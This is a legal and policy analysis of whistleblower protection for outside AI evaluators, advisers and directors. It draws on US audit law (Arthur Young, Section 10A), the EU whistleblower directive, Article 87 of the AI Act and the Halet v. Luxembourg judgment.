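Protecting advisers who report problems could leave more problems unfixed if it discourages developers from seeking advice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 developers each bring a serious problem to an adviser, and 90 fix it on the adviser's recommendation. If the law protects reporting, the adviser reports the other ten, and regulators get five of them to act. The total rises to 95 if every developer still asks for advice. But if six of the 100 keep quiet and leave their problems unfixed, the total falls to about 89, below the 90 fixed without protection.

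The result depends on which developers stop asking for advice. If the six would have ignored it anyway, the only fixes lost are the three that regulators would have obtained. The total is then 92, still better than with no protection. A developer that intends to fix its problems has less to fear from a report, so those that stop asking may mainly be ones that would have ignored the advice. But an honest manager could also worry that an outsider will misunderstand a half-finished discussion, and nobody knows how common that is.

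Developers also run a similar risk with their own staff. In California, a safety employee who attends the meeting with the consultant can already report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, so letting the consultant report too changes less than it first appears. However, a developer needs safety staff but can often do without a consultant.

### The dispute over Amerada's audit papers

Arthur Young & Co., an accounting firm, audited the oil company Amerada Hess. As part of the audit, it had to check that Amerada had set aside enough money for extra taxes it might owe. Auditors do this by asking managers about doubtful positions on past tax returns, working through the worst case, and estimating how likely each position is to fail and how much the company would then owe. The resulting "tax accrual workpapers" show where a company's tax returns are weakest.

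In 1975 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began a routine audit of Amerada's taxes for 1972 to 1974. It found $7,830 of questionable payments from a "special disbursement account" and opened a criminal investigation. It then summoned all of Young's files on Amerada, including the workpapers. Amerada told Young to refuse, and the IRS went to court.

The trial court ordered Young to hand over everything. A divided appeals court agreed that the workpapers were relevant but protected them, because it feared that companies would otherwise withhold information from their auditors, leaving investors with less reliable accounts. It modelled the protection on the rule that shields a lawyer's preparations for a lawsuit. The IRS might have overcome the protection by showing a greater need for the papers.

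### Why the Court treated auditors differently from lawyers

In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this protection. Chief Justice Warren Burger first relied on the tax statute, in which Congress had given the IRS broad power to demand records. Federal law recognised no privilege between accountants and clients, and he thought only Congress should create one.

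Burger then distinguished auditors from lawyers. A lawyer is the client's confidential adviser and advocate, who must present the client's case as favourably as possible. An independent auditor certifies accounts that the public relies on, and so "owes ultimate allegiance to the corporation's creditors and stockholders" and to investors generally, even though the company pays for the audit.

Burger also answered the candour argument. An auditor may not just take a client's word that its tax reserves are adequate. If the auditor notices that managers are holding back information, it cannot give the accounts an unqualified opinion, the most favourable kind. It must qualify the opinion, give an adverse one, or state that it cannot reach a conclusion. Any of these would alarm investors and lenders, and Burger thought responsible managers would not risk that to conceal a doubtful tax position.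 In a footnote, he added that secrecy could itself damage audits, since investors who saw the auditor as the company's advocate might stop trusting its opinion.

This is a good answer when the auditor can tell that something is missing, but a weaker one when a manager hides a fact the auditor has no reason to suspect, because the auditor will still give a clean opinion. Burger reasoned from managers' incentives and cited no data on how frank they were. He accepted that companies' openness with their auditors is desirable, and left it to Congress to weigh this against the government's need for information.

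Amerada could not have expected complete secrecy, because the SEC or an investor suing the company could have obtained the same workpapers. The IRS had also adopted guidelines that reduced the threat to candour. Its examiners were to seek workpapers only in unusual circumstances, with a senior official's written approval and after trying to get the facts from the company itself.

An annotated copy of the Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Arthur Young & Co* (1984) carries a warning that a later statute casts doubt on the decision. The statute is probably section 7525 of the tax code, which since 1998 has given some tax advice from accountants the same confidentiality as advice from lawyers. If so, it fits Burger's distinction quite well, because it protects accountants' advice to clients but not their audits for investors.

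*Arthur Young* concerned a government summons, which an auditor has little choice but to answer. A client may feel more betrayed by an auditor who goes to the authorities unasked, so the decision supports whistleblowers only indirectly. Auditors' duty to report on their own initiative came from a separate law.

### Auditors' duty to report illegal acts

Since 1995, Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act has required auditors of public companies to report illegal acts to management and the audit committee (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). The auditor must first decide whether the act probably happened, and need not report one that is clearly inconsequential.

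The section defines an illegal act as a breach of any law, not just securities law. If the financial auditor of a publicly traded AI developer came across signs that the developer had broken SB 53, it would apparently have to raise them with the audit committee. The auditor's duty goes further only if three conditions are met:

- the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts;
- senior managers have not taken timely and appropriate action, and the board has not made them do so;
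- this failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit opinion or the auditor's resignation.

The first condition would often exclude AI safety violations, because SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Lawsuits or lost customers could still make a violation material.

When all three conditions are met, the deadlines are short. If the auditor reports its conclusions to the board on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by Tuesday and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC by Wednesday, whether or not it resigns. Congress set no deadline for the earlier stage, when managers have a chance to correct the problem, so weeks or months could pass before the auditor reports to the board.

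Section 10A also protects the audit firm from private lawsuits over the findings in a report it sends to the SEC under these rules, and the SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to send one. Auditors are therefore better placed than most AI evaluators. It is hard to accuse a firm of disloyalty for making a report that the law requires, and a client gains little by looking for a more discreet auditor, because every auditor has the same duty.

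### Evidence on whether clients became less frank

Auditors have rarely used the last step of section 10A. The SEC received 29 reports between the start of the requirement in 1996 and 15 May 2003, according to *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by GAO, the investigative office of Congress. By then the SEC had taken action against eight of the companies and was investigating ten more. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem or stopped trading.

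The accounting profession explained the low number of reports by saying that managers and boards usually deal with an illegal act once the auditor tells them about it. On this view, the low number is evidence that the duty works, because the threat of a report to the SEC gives the auditor more influence inside the company. But auditors may also have failed to report illegal acts, or clients may have hidden them. A lack of misconduct doesn't explain the low number, because the period included the last years of Enron, whose auditor signed off on its misleading accounts.

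There is a little evidence that auditors failed to report. According to GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000), the SEC had identified seven further cases in which a report might have been due. The SEC concluded that four involved no apparent illegal act requiring a report, and it was pursuing the other three. By May 2003, it had brought seven actions against auditors for not reporting.

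None of these figures measures candour. Fewer reports could mean that clients tell their auditors less or that they correct their mistakes. Public companies kept hiring auditors after 1984 and 1996, but this proves little either, because they had to. A better test would compare what similar companies told their auditors before and after the rules changed, and researchers would have to uncover facts the companies had concealed. Without such evidence, the candour argument remains plausible but only weakly supports denying protection to everyone who works for a client.

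### Rules for accountants since section 10A

Since 2017, the international ethics code for accountants has allowed them to report a client's suspected breach of law to a public authority, in sufficiently serious cases, without violating the duty of confidentiality. It does not require a report unless national law does. The code covers accountants who advise clients as well as those who audit them, but its requirements are stricter for auditors. Under the code, accountants should also consider whether the law would protect them from liability or retaliation, so a country with weak whistleblower laws may get fewer reports.

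A US attempt to make auditors look harder for illegal acts has stalled. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies, proposed the change in 2023. Some investor advocates supported the project and audit firms criticised it, according to *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* (Ho, 2026). In November 2024, shortly after Donald Trump's election, a spokesperson said the board would take no further action on it that year (quoted in *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now*, Ho, 2024). The board's new leaders abandoned nearly all of their predecessors' pending projects in May 2026, according to *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

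The subject came back within weeks, when the PCAOB asked the public in June whether it should reconsider the rules on clients' illegal acts. The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026) recommended giving the project priority. The center represents audit firms, so the firms may have objected more to the details of the 2023 proposal than to the idea of revising the rules. By November, PCAOB staff were developing a plan to modernise the standard and align it with section 10A, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*.

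A duty to search also affects the candour argument, because the more an auditor finds out independently, the less the client's candour matters. But searching costs money, and a client that expects to be reported may make it more expensive.

### Voluntary access to AI models

Burger's answer to the candour argument assumed that a company needs an auditor's favourable opinion. In most places, an AI developer does not need an evaluator's approval to release a model. If it dislikes the risk of being reported, it can refuse access, and the public may never learn that it considered an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. The candour argument is therefore considerably stronger for AI developers than it was for Amerada.

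Evaluators also depend heavily on what developers tell them. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit of a developer could provide. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and accept most of the company's statements. They can find obvious gaps but not intentional concealment. At the second level, auditors work for months and rely mainly on direct evidence, so they can discover that a developer has selected favourable results. They still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. Only the two highest levels are designed to detect most deception, and in January 2026 neither was practical.

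If developers were less frank, today's evaluations would therefore be worse or more expensive. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the second. An evaluator that could no longer trust a developer's account of its tests would need an audit closer to the second level.

Yet much of what developers want to keep secret has little to do with wrongdoing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list the reasons developers hesitate to give evaluators deep access. Competitors could copy a model's design or training methods, thieves could steal the model, and criminals could use details of its safeguards to get around them. A confidential report to a regulator about a hidden danger creates few of these risks, especially if it contains only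 the relevant evidence.

Some of the secrets on their list are more suspicious. A developer may conceal its training data to avoid copyright claims, or obscure which version of a model it has submitted because the version that tests well is not the one it wants to sell. Protecting evaluators who report such things would not reduce candour much, because such a developer is already not being candid.

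Evaluators can also learn a great deal without being told, because they can run tests themselves, whereas a consultant might hear of a failed test from a manager. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators need to keep their test questions private from developers, who might otherwise train a model to pass. Neither side, then, was ever completely open with the other. A developer can limit what evaluators find through their own testing only by restricting their access, since it cannot prevent them from noticing what a model does.

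Refusing access can also hurt a developer's business. Brundage and colleagues expect outside audits to help developers win cautious business and government customers and get insurance. They also recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, much as a financial auditor would refuse to give a clean opinion. This would restore part of the pressure that Burger relied on. It would have less effect on a developer that sells little to outside customers, and auditors could not draw the inference about a developer that never invited an evaluator.

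Legislation could change this by making evaluations compulsory, as Illinois will for large developers from 2028. There are precedents outside finance. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes how the European Union requires audits of very large online platforms, with access to source code and relevant data, and outside assessment of high-risk medical devices. A developer could still be unhelpful during a compulsory evaluation, but it could not avoid one by threatening to withdraw.

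### Directors, advisers and evaluators

The argument affects directors, advisers and evaluators differently, because they work for different people and have different ways to act on what they learn.

| | Director | Adviser | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the work serves | The company and its owners | The client | People who rely on the findings, as well as the developer |
| Power to act inside the company | Can question managers and vote; a majority can usually replace the chief executive | Can recommend action or resign | Can record a finding, but usually cannot delay a release |
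| Duty of confidence | Comes with the office | Strongest for lawyers; largely contractual for consultants | Set mainly by the access agreement |
| What the person can lose | The seat and its influence | The client, and others who value discretion | Access that only a few companies can provide |

Directors have the best reason to try to solve a problem internally, because they may be able to. A director who goes to a regulator before raising a concern with the board may bypass colleagues who would have acted, and managers may tell the board less afterwards. But a director has only one vote, so if the others refuse to act or are themselves involved, the director has little power left and a strong case for protection.

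The candour argument is strongest for advisers, because nobody outside the company relies on their advice and it may be worthless if the client hides the facts. A developer should be able to discuss a bad idea with a consultant and then reject it. But the need for candour does not justify silence when the developer goes ahead with something seriously dangerous or asks the consultant to help conceal it. Lawyers need separate rules, since courts and legislatures have long accepted that people need confidential legal advice.

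Evaluators resemble the auditor in *Arthur Young* when they publish findings for others to use. A developer that cites an outside evaluation to reassure customers or regulators can hardly complain that the evaluator owes those readers honesty. Evaluators also have less power than directors to prevent a release. But they lack an auditor's legal standing and can lose access for any reason, so they need protection more than auditors do.

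These roles overlap in practice. An evaluator may publish a report on a model and also privately advise the developer on how to fix its safeguards. METR has given OpenAI private reports with far more detail than the public versions. A developer might reasonably expect the advice, but not the published conclusions, to stay confidential, even though the same conversation may contribute to both.

Securities law deals with this overlap by separating the jobs. Section 10A prohibits an auditor from providing nine types of other service to a company while auditing it, including legal services, management functions and outsourced internal audit. Brundage and colleagues also want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting at AI developers. Few people can do either job, so a complete ban on doing both could leave some evaluations without qualified staff. At a minimum, an access agreement could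 specify which work is confidential advice and which will support a public conclusion. It should not allow a developer to label everything as advice.

### Possible compromises

A law could require evaluators to report internally first. An honest developer would then have time to correct a mistake, and managers could speak openly with less risk. However, a dishonest developer would also learn whom to punish. Section 10A reduces this problem by having the auditor report to the audit committee or the board, not just to the managers responsible. An AI rule could do the same, with a short fixed period for a response. The SEC's 120-day wait for awards would be much too long, since a developer could release a model well before then. The rule should also include exceptions for imminent danger and destruction of evidence, similar to those in New York's law.

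Another option is to protect reports to a regulator but not to the public. This would deal with most developers' legitimate worries about competitors and theft. The Section 10A reporting duty has operated since 1996 without reports being made public. But an evaluator has to trust the regulator to understand the evidence and act on it. If the regulator does nothing, the public may use a model without knowing of a danger that officials and the developer both know about.

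Public notice when an evaluator leaves could help without revealing secrets. When GAO studied section 10A, a public company had five business days to disclose that its auditor had resigned or been dismissed, and it had to describe certain disagreements. The SEC received about 2,800 such notices in the 2002 fiscal year, compared with 29 section 10A reports in more than seven years. Most auditors presumably leave for ordinary reasons, but SEC staff could use the notices to look for cases in which an auditor should have filed a report but did not. A similar rule for AI would prevent a developer from quietly dropping an evaluator, which METR's 2026 pilot allowed. It would work best if the evaluator could correct a misleading notice.

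Developers could also make contractual promises before any law requires them. Brundage and colleagues recommend access agreements that define when a developer may restrict or revoke access, with independent mediation for disputes. The board, senior executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full audit report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. They also suggest that developers promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers who identify vulnerabilities in good faith, or retaliate against them in other ways. These promises would be useful during an evaluation, but they would not oblige the developer to sign another agreement afterwards.

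A duty to report, like the one in section 10A, would apply to every evaluator, so a developer could not choose one known for keeping quiet, and an evaluator could explain that the law required it to report. But a duty threatens developers more than permission to report does, so it would probably cause more of them to refuse voluntary access. It makes most sense for compulsory audits. For voluntary evaluations, protecting a limited right to tell a regulator about a violation or a serious danger seems a better balance.

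Evaluators would also need protection from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who usually have much less money than developers, may avoid the riskiest systems for fear that a company will sue over an unfavourable result. They recommend a legal safe harbour for auditors who follow good practice, as long as either the auditor or the developer remains responsible for harm. Section 10A's protection against private lawsuits is a useful precedent, but it covers only audit firms and their reports to the SEC.

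### The test case

The candour argument is fairly weak against the researcher in the test case. The researcher produced the unfavourable result by testing the model, not from anything the developer had said in confidence. The developer then published a safety report that left the result out. If it had wanted frank private advice, it could have sought that separately. The argument about access is stronger, because the developer had granted access voluntarily and without payment, and might refuse it to other organisations in future.

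Section 10A would not help the researcher, because the evaluation organisation is not an accounting firm auditing the developer's accounts. Under a similar duty for AI evaluators, the organisation would first tell the developer's board about the omission. If the board corrected the report or showed that the result was unreliable, the matter could end there. Otherwise, the organisation would have to tell the regulator, and would have no reason to dismiss the researcher for doing what the law required of the organisation itself. The developer could still withhold its next model unless the law also restricted that.

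The unpaid adviser is a harder case. Suppose the developer showed the adviser a draft and asked whether to include the result. The developer should be free to have that discussion, and if the adviser went to the authorities before the developer had decided, other developers would be discouraged from asking. Once the developer publishes a report that the adviser reasonably believes is dangerously misleading, there is much less reason to keep the discussion confidential. A director who saw the same draft could demand an explanation and call for a vote before publication, and should normally do so before going to a regulator.

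## The European Union's whistleblower directive and the LuxLeaks judgment

European Union law protects outside evaluators better than American law does, at least on paper. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires member states to protect people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, whether or not they are employees. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its greatest weakness for evaluators is geographical, because METR and others who test advanced models work outside the EU.

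The right to freedom of expression can also protect people in Europe who disclose secrets, even if the secrets reveal nothing illegal. The leading judgment is *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), in which the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an employee of the accounting firm PwC who leaked clients' tax documents.

### The groups in Article 4

The directive sets minimum standards, which member states had to write into their own laws by December 2021. Article 4 lists the people every state must protect, and a state may choose to protect others as well.

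Article 4 of the directive covers employees, meaning anyone who works under another's direction for pay, including part-time, temporary and agency staff and civil servants. It also covers the self-employed, so a freelance tester doesn't have to prove that they were really an employee, as they would have to in California. The recitals, which explain the reasons for the directive, mention consultants as people well placed to notice breaches.

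The directive also protects shareholders and members of a company's management or supervisory bodies, including non-executive directors. Few American laws protect a director who is not also an employee.

Volunteers and trainees qualify for the directive's protection even if they are unpaid. According to the recitals, retaliation against volunteers can include no longer using their services, much like what Nathan Labenz says OpenAI did to him. The directive would have covered someone in his position, but he would still have needed to report a breach of EU law.

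Article 4 also covers people who work under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, such as the staff of a firm that a developer pays to test a model. The staff of a non-profit that tests the model for free may not fit this description, but they are still covered as employees of the non-profit, because under Article 5 a person can report a breach at "another organisation" with which they have contact through their work. New York's section 740, by contrast, covers only the employer's own conduct.

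The directive also protects people who report what they learned in a job that has ended, or while applying for a job or negotiating a contract. An evaluator who noticed a breach during talks about access would qualify even if the talks failed.

Unlike most American whistleblower laws, the directive also protects legal entities that the whistleblower owns, works for or is otherwise connected with through work. An evaluation organisation can therefore have rights against a developer because one of its researchers made a report. However, only a natural person can be a "reporting person". If an evaluation organisation sent a report in its own name, the developer could argue that no protected person had made it, so it would be safer for a named researcher to submit the report.

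### Retaliation, secrecy and proof

Article 19 prohibits "any form of retaliation". Its long list of examples includes damage to a person's reputation, loss of business, blacklisting across an industry, and the early termination or cancellation of a contract for goods or services. A developer that cancelled a freelance tester's contract because of a report would plainly violate this article. The recitals add that retaliation against an organisation can include refusing to provide it with services, which fits the withdrawal of access to a model fairly well. The prohibition covers others as well as employers, and member states must penalise any person or company that retaliates or brings a vexatious lawsuit.

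Under Article 21, a person who reports under the directive does not violate any restriction on disclosure if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. If a developer sues for breach of secrecy or disclosure of trade secrets, the person can rely on the report to ask the court to dismiss the case. This protection goes further than the American trade-secret immunity, which left Michael Pircio's employer free to pursue part of its contract claim. Under Article 24, no agreement can waive or limit these rights, so a clause requiring the developer's written approval could not prevent a protected report.

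The directive does not excuse a person who obtained information by committing a separate crime, such as hacking. It also requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information.

A whistleblower who goes to court only has to show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and whoever caused it must prove that they had "duly justified grounds". This is easier for the whistleblower than the American two-step test. But the presumption refers to harm suffered by the reporting person, so an evaluation organisation that lost its access might have to prove that this happened because of the report.

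The directive requires member states to provide full compensation and, where appropriate, temporary relief while a case continues. A court could perhaps order a developer to restore an evaluator's access during that time, which might help the evaluator more than damages several years later. The directive does not provide awards for reporting.

The directive lets a whistleblower report to a public authority without first reporting internally. This suits outside evaluators, because companies don't have to open their internal channels to anyone but their own workers. The authority must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and explain what it is doing within three months, or six in justified cases. Ganz and Koch cite these deadlines in their advice to American legislators, because people often stay silent if they expect nothing to happen.

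The directive also protects a person who goes public if the authority has not taken appropriate action by the deadline, or if the person reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The protection also applies if going to the authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve little, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence. An evaluator who found a serious danger in a model due for release next week might qualify, while an American evaluator who went to a journalist would be taking a much greater risk.

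### Lawyers, doctors and auditors

The directive leaves legal and medical privilege intact, so a developer's lawyer cannot use it to reveal what the client said in confidence. It has no similar exemption for auditors. According to the recitals, members of other professions can qualify for protection even if their professional rules make the information confidential, as long as reporting it is necessary to reveal a breach. In effect, the EU accepted the candour argument for lawyers and health care providers but not for auditors or consultants.

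A developer might try to take advantage of this by hiring an evaluator through its lawyers. National law on privilege would then determine whether the test results were confidential legal communications or ordinary facts.

The directive also leaves rules on classified information unchanged. This could affect evaluators who work with governments to test whether a model can explain how to make weapons, since some of their findings may be classified.

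### Breaches of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of infringements of the act and to the protection of the people who report them, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*. In a guide to the two laws, Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a powerful general-purpose model has inadequate cybersecurity. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, and they include the models behind chatbots.

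To be protected, an evaluator must reasonably suspect a breach of the law. Danger alone is not enough, which makes the directive narrower on this point than New York's section 740. The AI Act narrows this difference by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a developer that ignored a serious danger would often be violating this duty. The directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, attempts to conceal a breach, and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording.

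Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether a person could report risks that arise only from a developer's internal use of a model. This is a significant gap for evaluators, who increasingly test models used internally. A researcher who found a problem during an exercise like METR's 2026 pilot could not be sure that the AI Act covered it.

Gaps in national laws may also cause difficulties. All member states had adopted whistleblower laws by July 2025, but a 2024 European Commission report found that several fell short on the breaches they covered and on protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch warned that some states might be slow to add the AI Act to their laws. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so in a state that has not updated its law, a developer could dispute whether Article 87 is enough to support a claim.

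The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the changes are not known to have altered Article 87 or delayed its start. Anyone planning to rely on Article 87 should still check the amended act and the law of the country where they work.

### The AI Office's reporting channel

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people who are "professionally connected" to the provider of a general-purpose model or of another AI system that the office supervises. The Commission's examples include current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and members of management bodies, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

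These examples do not include employees of evaluation organisations. But Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, adds contractors to the list, and AIWI understands the channel to be open to anyone who obtained the information in a professional context. A researcher who tests a model under an access agreement seems to be "professionally connected" on any ordinary reading of the phrase.

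People can report anonymously, in any official EU language, and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the office ask them questions and report its progress without learning who they are. The office also promises a high standard of confidentiality and has internal procedures to protect identities. These measures cannot help much if the developer can guess who made the report. The directive still protects people who report anonymously if someone later identifies them.

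The AI Office's reporting channel does not itself protect anyone against retaliation. When it opened, the Commission warned that people who breached a confidentiality agreement to report a violation of the AI Act had no legal protection yet. They gained that protection in August 2026. The directive treats reports to EU bodies like reports to national authorities, so a report to the AI Office should now be protected. Koivula and Koch, who wrote before the channel existed, expected reports to national authorities to receive the strongest protection, so a cautious evaluator could report to both the AI Office and a national authority.

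People without a professional connection can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which is not anonymous. Organisations can use it too, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a comparison of the two channels by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. An evaluation organisation can therefore complain in its own name, but a complaint does not in itself bring protection against retaliation.

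### Unpaid, foreign and uninvited evaluators

An unpaid evaluation organisation has a good argument for protection when one of its researchers reports a breach, because it is a legal entity for which the researcher works and the recitals do not require payment. It probably does not matter whether an unpaid access agreement is a "contract for goods or services", since the list of forms of retaliation in Article 19 only gives examples. The developer has a stronger argument that the organisation does not depend on it economically, because the recitals justify protection mainly by economic vulnerability. However, they also extend protection to volunteers, who do not rely on the work for their income. It would be harder to show that a developer retaliated by refusing access to its next model, because it had never promised that access.

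Evaluators outside the EU have a more serious problem. Koivula and Koch explain that the directive applies only if EU law governs the professional relationship. Citizenship does not matter. They conclude that the directive covers a person who works in the EU under a foreign contract and a person who works abroad under an EU employment contract. A Californian who works for a Californian non-profit and tests a Californian developer's model has neither connection to the EU.

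The AI Act therefore reaches further than the protection for people who report breaches of it. The act applies to American developers that offer their models in the EU, so a researcher in California may well discover an infringement. The researcher can report it to the AI Office, but will probably have to rely on American law if the developer retaliates. AIWI notes that American insiders may qualify for protection through the SEC, but this would help only if the report also concerned securities law. Even an evaluator in Berlin could have trouble if the developer sued in California, because a court there might not apply the directive to a contract governed by Californian law.

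A researcher who tests a model without permission is in the weakest position. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) examines French law on outsiders who test online systems as ordinary users. It concludes that these auditors risk prosecution, whatever they find, unless the law or the platform gives them a right to audit.

Le Merrer and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of test. The first checks a precise rule. If a flight search site claims to list the cheapest flights first, a single expensive flight listed above a cheaper one disproves the claim. Such a counterexample is good evidence in court, but the test may use real people's data, which can itself be unlawful. The second kind sends invented queries to a system, builds a model that imitates it and studies the imitation. Courts would give this evidence less weight, so it is mostly useful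 for whistleblowing. Much AI safety research is closer to the second kind, because researchers invent prompts and look for dangerous behaviour without a precise rule to check.

The directive would probably not protect a university researcher who broke a chatbot's terms of service to test it. Its recitals describe people with privileged access to information and exclude "citizen bystanders", who do not depend on the company. The researcher could argue that they learned of the developer's breach through their work, and that the nature of the work does not matter. This argument would be stronger if the developer gave the researcher free computing credits and withdrew them after the report. If the researcher did qualify, Article 21 would protect them from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself.

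### How PwC's tax documents became public

PwC's Luxembourg office prepared tax returns for multinational companies and asked the tax authorities to approve their arrangements in advance. The approvals allowed some companies to pay far less than the legal rate. An auditor, identified in the judgment as A.D., copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents in October 2010, the day before leaving the firm. A.D. later gave them to a journalist, who used them in a television programme in May 2012.

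Ten days after the broadcast, Raphaël Halet, who still worked at PwC, offered the journalist more documents. In late 2012 he handed over 14 clients' tax returns and two letters by saving them as drafts in an email account they both had the password to. The journalist used some of them in a second programme. In November 2014 an international group of journalists published both sets of documents, and the affair became known as LuxLeaks. PwC dismissed Halet the following month.

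In 2016 a Luxembourg court convicted Halet and A.D. of theft, fraudulent access to a computer system, breach of commercial and professional secrecy, and laundering. Halet received a nine-month suspended prison sentence and a fine of €1,000. The appeal court set aside his conviction for breach of commercial secrecy and removed the prison sentence, but kept the fine.

The appeal court accepted that Halet had acted in good faith and that his documents were genuine, but it refused to treat him as a whistleblower. It found that his documents added nothing essential or new to what A.D. had already revealed about the tax arrangements, and that the harm to PwC outweighed the public interest. A.D. was eventually acquitted over the tax documents, but not over internal training material copied at the same time, although the court suspended sentencing. A.D.'s case suggests that evaluators should take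 only the documents that reveal the problem.

### The Grand Chamber's judgment

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU institution, hears claims that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. A chamber of seven judges ruled against Halet in 2021. On 14 February 2023, however, the Grand Chamber ruled by 12 votes to 5 that Luxembourg had violated Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression.

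The court weighed six criteria from an earlier case, *Guja v. Moldova* (2008).

| Criterion | Finding in Halet's case |
|---|---|
| Other channels for the disclosure | PwC's work was legal and part of its normal business, so complaining to managers would not have helped, and going to the media was acceptable |
| Public interest | The returns helped ordinary people understand how well-known companies reduced their taxes |
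| Authenticity | The documents were genuine |
| Harm | PwC's reputation suffered, with no proof of lasting damage; the leak also affected clients, professional secrecy and the prevention of theft |
| Good faith | Halet did not act for profit or to harm PwC |
| Severity of the punishment | A criminal conviction on top of dismissal was disproportionate, even with a small fine |

The dispute was mainly about how to balance public interest against harm. The Grand Chamber rejected the idea that a disclosure must start a new debate. It reasoned that people sometimes have to raise the same alarm several times before anyone acts, and that a tax return is easier for the public to understand than a complex ruling.

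Professional secrecy counted against Halet. The court accepted that secrecy serves the public, because clients need to trust certain professionals, and that breaching it can be a crime. It criticised the Luxembourg court for considering only the harm to PwC, and also weighed the clients' interests, the theft and the breach of secrecy against him. Halet still won because the court considered the debate about multinational companies' taxes important enough to outweigh all of these, so another professional who leaked less important secrets could lose.

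The court also said that the public interest is usually greatest when a disclosure reveals illegal conduct, weaker when the conduct is legal but reprehensible, and weaker still when the information only contributes to a public controversy. Four of the dissenting judges objected that almost anything could fall into the last category, including a politician's state of health. They would let journalists publish such secrets but still punish the doctor or banker who leaked them. They also warned that the uncertainty could undermine trust in employment and other private relationships, a concern similar to the candour argument.

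The dissenters were right that the outcome is hard to predict. Courts had ruled against Halet four times before he won, more than ten years after the leak. The Grand Chamber awarded him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 of the more than €77,000 he had claimed for costs.

### Freedom of expression for AI evaluators

*Halet* could help an evaluator who is not an employee, because the court looks at the actual working relationship rather than legal status. The court protects whistleblowers because they owe a duty of loyalty or secrecy, and because they depend economically on the organisation that might retaliate. An evaluator with an access agreement has a duty of secrecy. The economic argument is weaker for a researcher whose salary comes from donations, but a developer that controls access can still end the researcher's work.

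An uninvited tester who has no inside information and no duty of secrecy to the developer would not count as a whistleblower under the court's case law. They could still rely on the ordinary right to freedom of expression. That route is easier in one respect, because a person with no duty of loyalty does not have to show that they tried other channels before going public.

Article 10 also covers some disclosures that the directive does not. An evaluator who revealed a legal but reckless decision could argue that the public interest outweighed the developer's interest in secrecy. Revealing evidence that a developer ignored a failed test would be easier to justify than revealing instructions for getting around a model's safeguards, because the court considers all the harm a disclosure may cause. Motive is irrelevant under the directive, but an evaluator who reported a developer out of anger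 over lost access could have a weaker claim under Article 10.

However, Halet's claim was against Luxembourg for convicting him, not against PwC for dismissing him. Similarly, an evaluator could not take a developer to the court in Strasbourg for ending access. But if a national court ordered the evaluator to pay damages for breaching an access agreement, the evaluator could argue that the order violated Article 10.

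### The test case

Suppose the researcher in the test case works in an EU country and, after 2 August 2026, tells the AI Office that the developer left an unfavourable result out of its published safety report. The omission may not be an infringement in itself, because the AI Act regulates how developers handle risks and what they tell regulators more than what they publish. The researcher has better grounds if the result suggests that the developer failed to assess a systemic risk, or if the developer also kept it from the AI Office. The researcher may not know what the office received, but needs only a reasonable suspicion.

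| Claim | Likely position for people who work in the EU |
|---|---|
| Researcher against the evaluation organisation | Likely |
| Researcher against the developer | Likely, unless national law covers only retaliation by employers |
| Evaluation organisation against the developer | Possible, though it may have to prove why it lost access |
| Paid individual contractor against the developer | Likely |
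| Unpaid adviser against the developer | Likely, unless the information is legally privileged |
| Director against the developer | Likely |

If the evaluation organisation had closed the whole project, a court might accept that the closure justified the dismissal. The researcher could still bring a claim against the developer, whose decision to end access led to the closure. Under most of the American laws, the non-profit would bear the whole cost.

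The freedom to end a voluntary arrangement would not be a sufficient defence if the developer ended the arrangement because of the report. The developer would have a better defence if it had closed its testing programme to every outside organisation at the same time.

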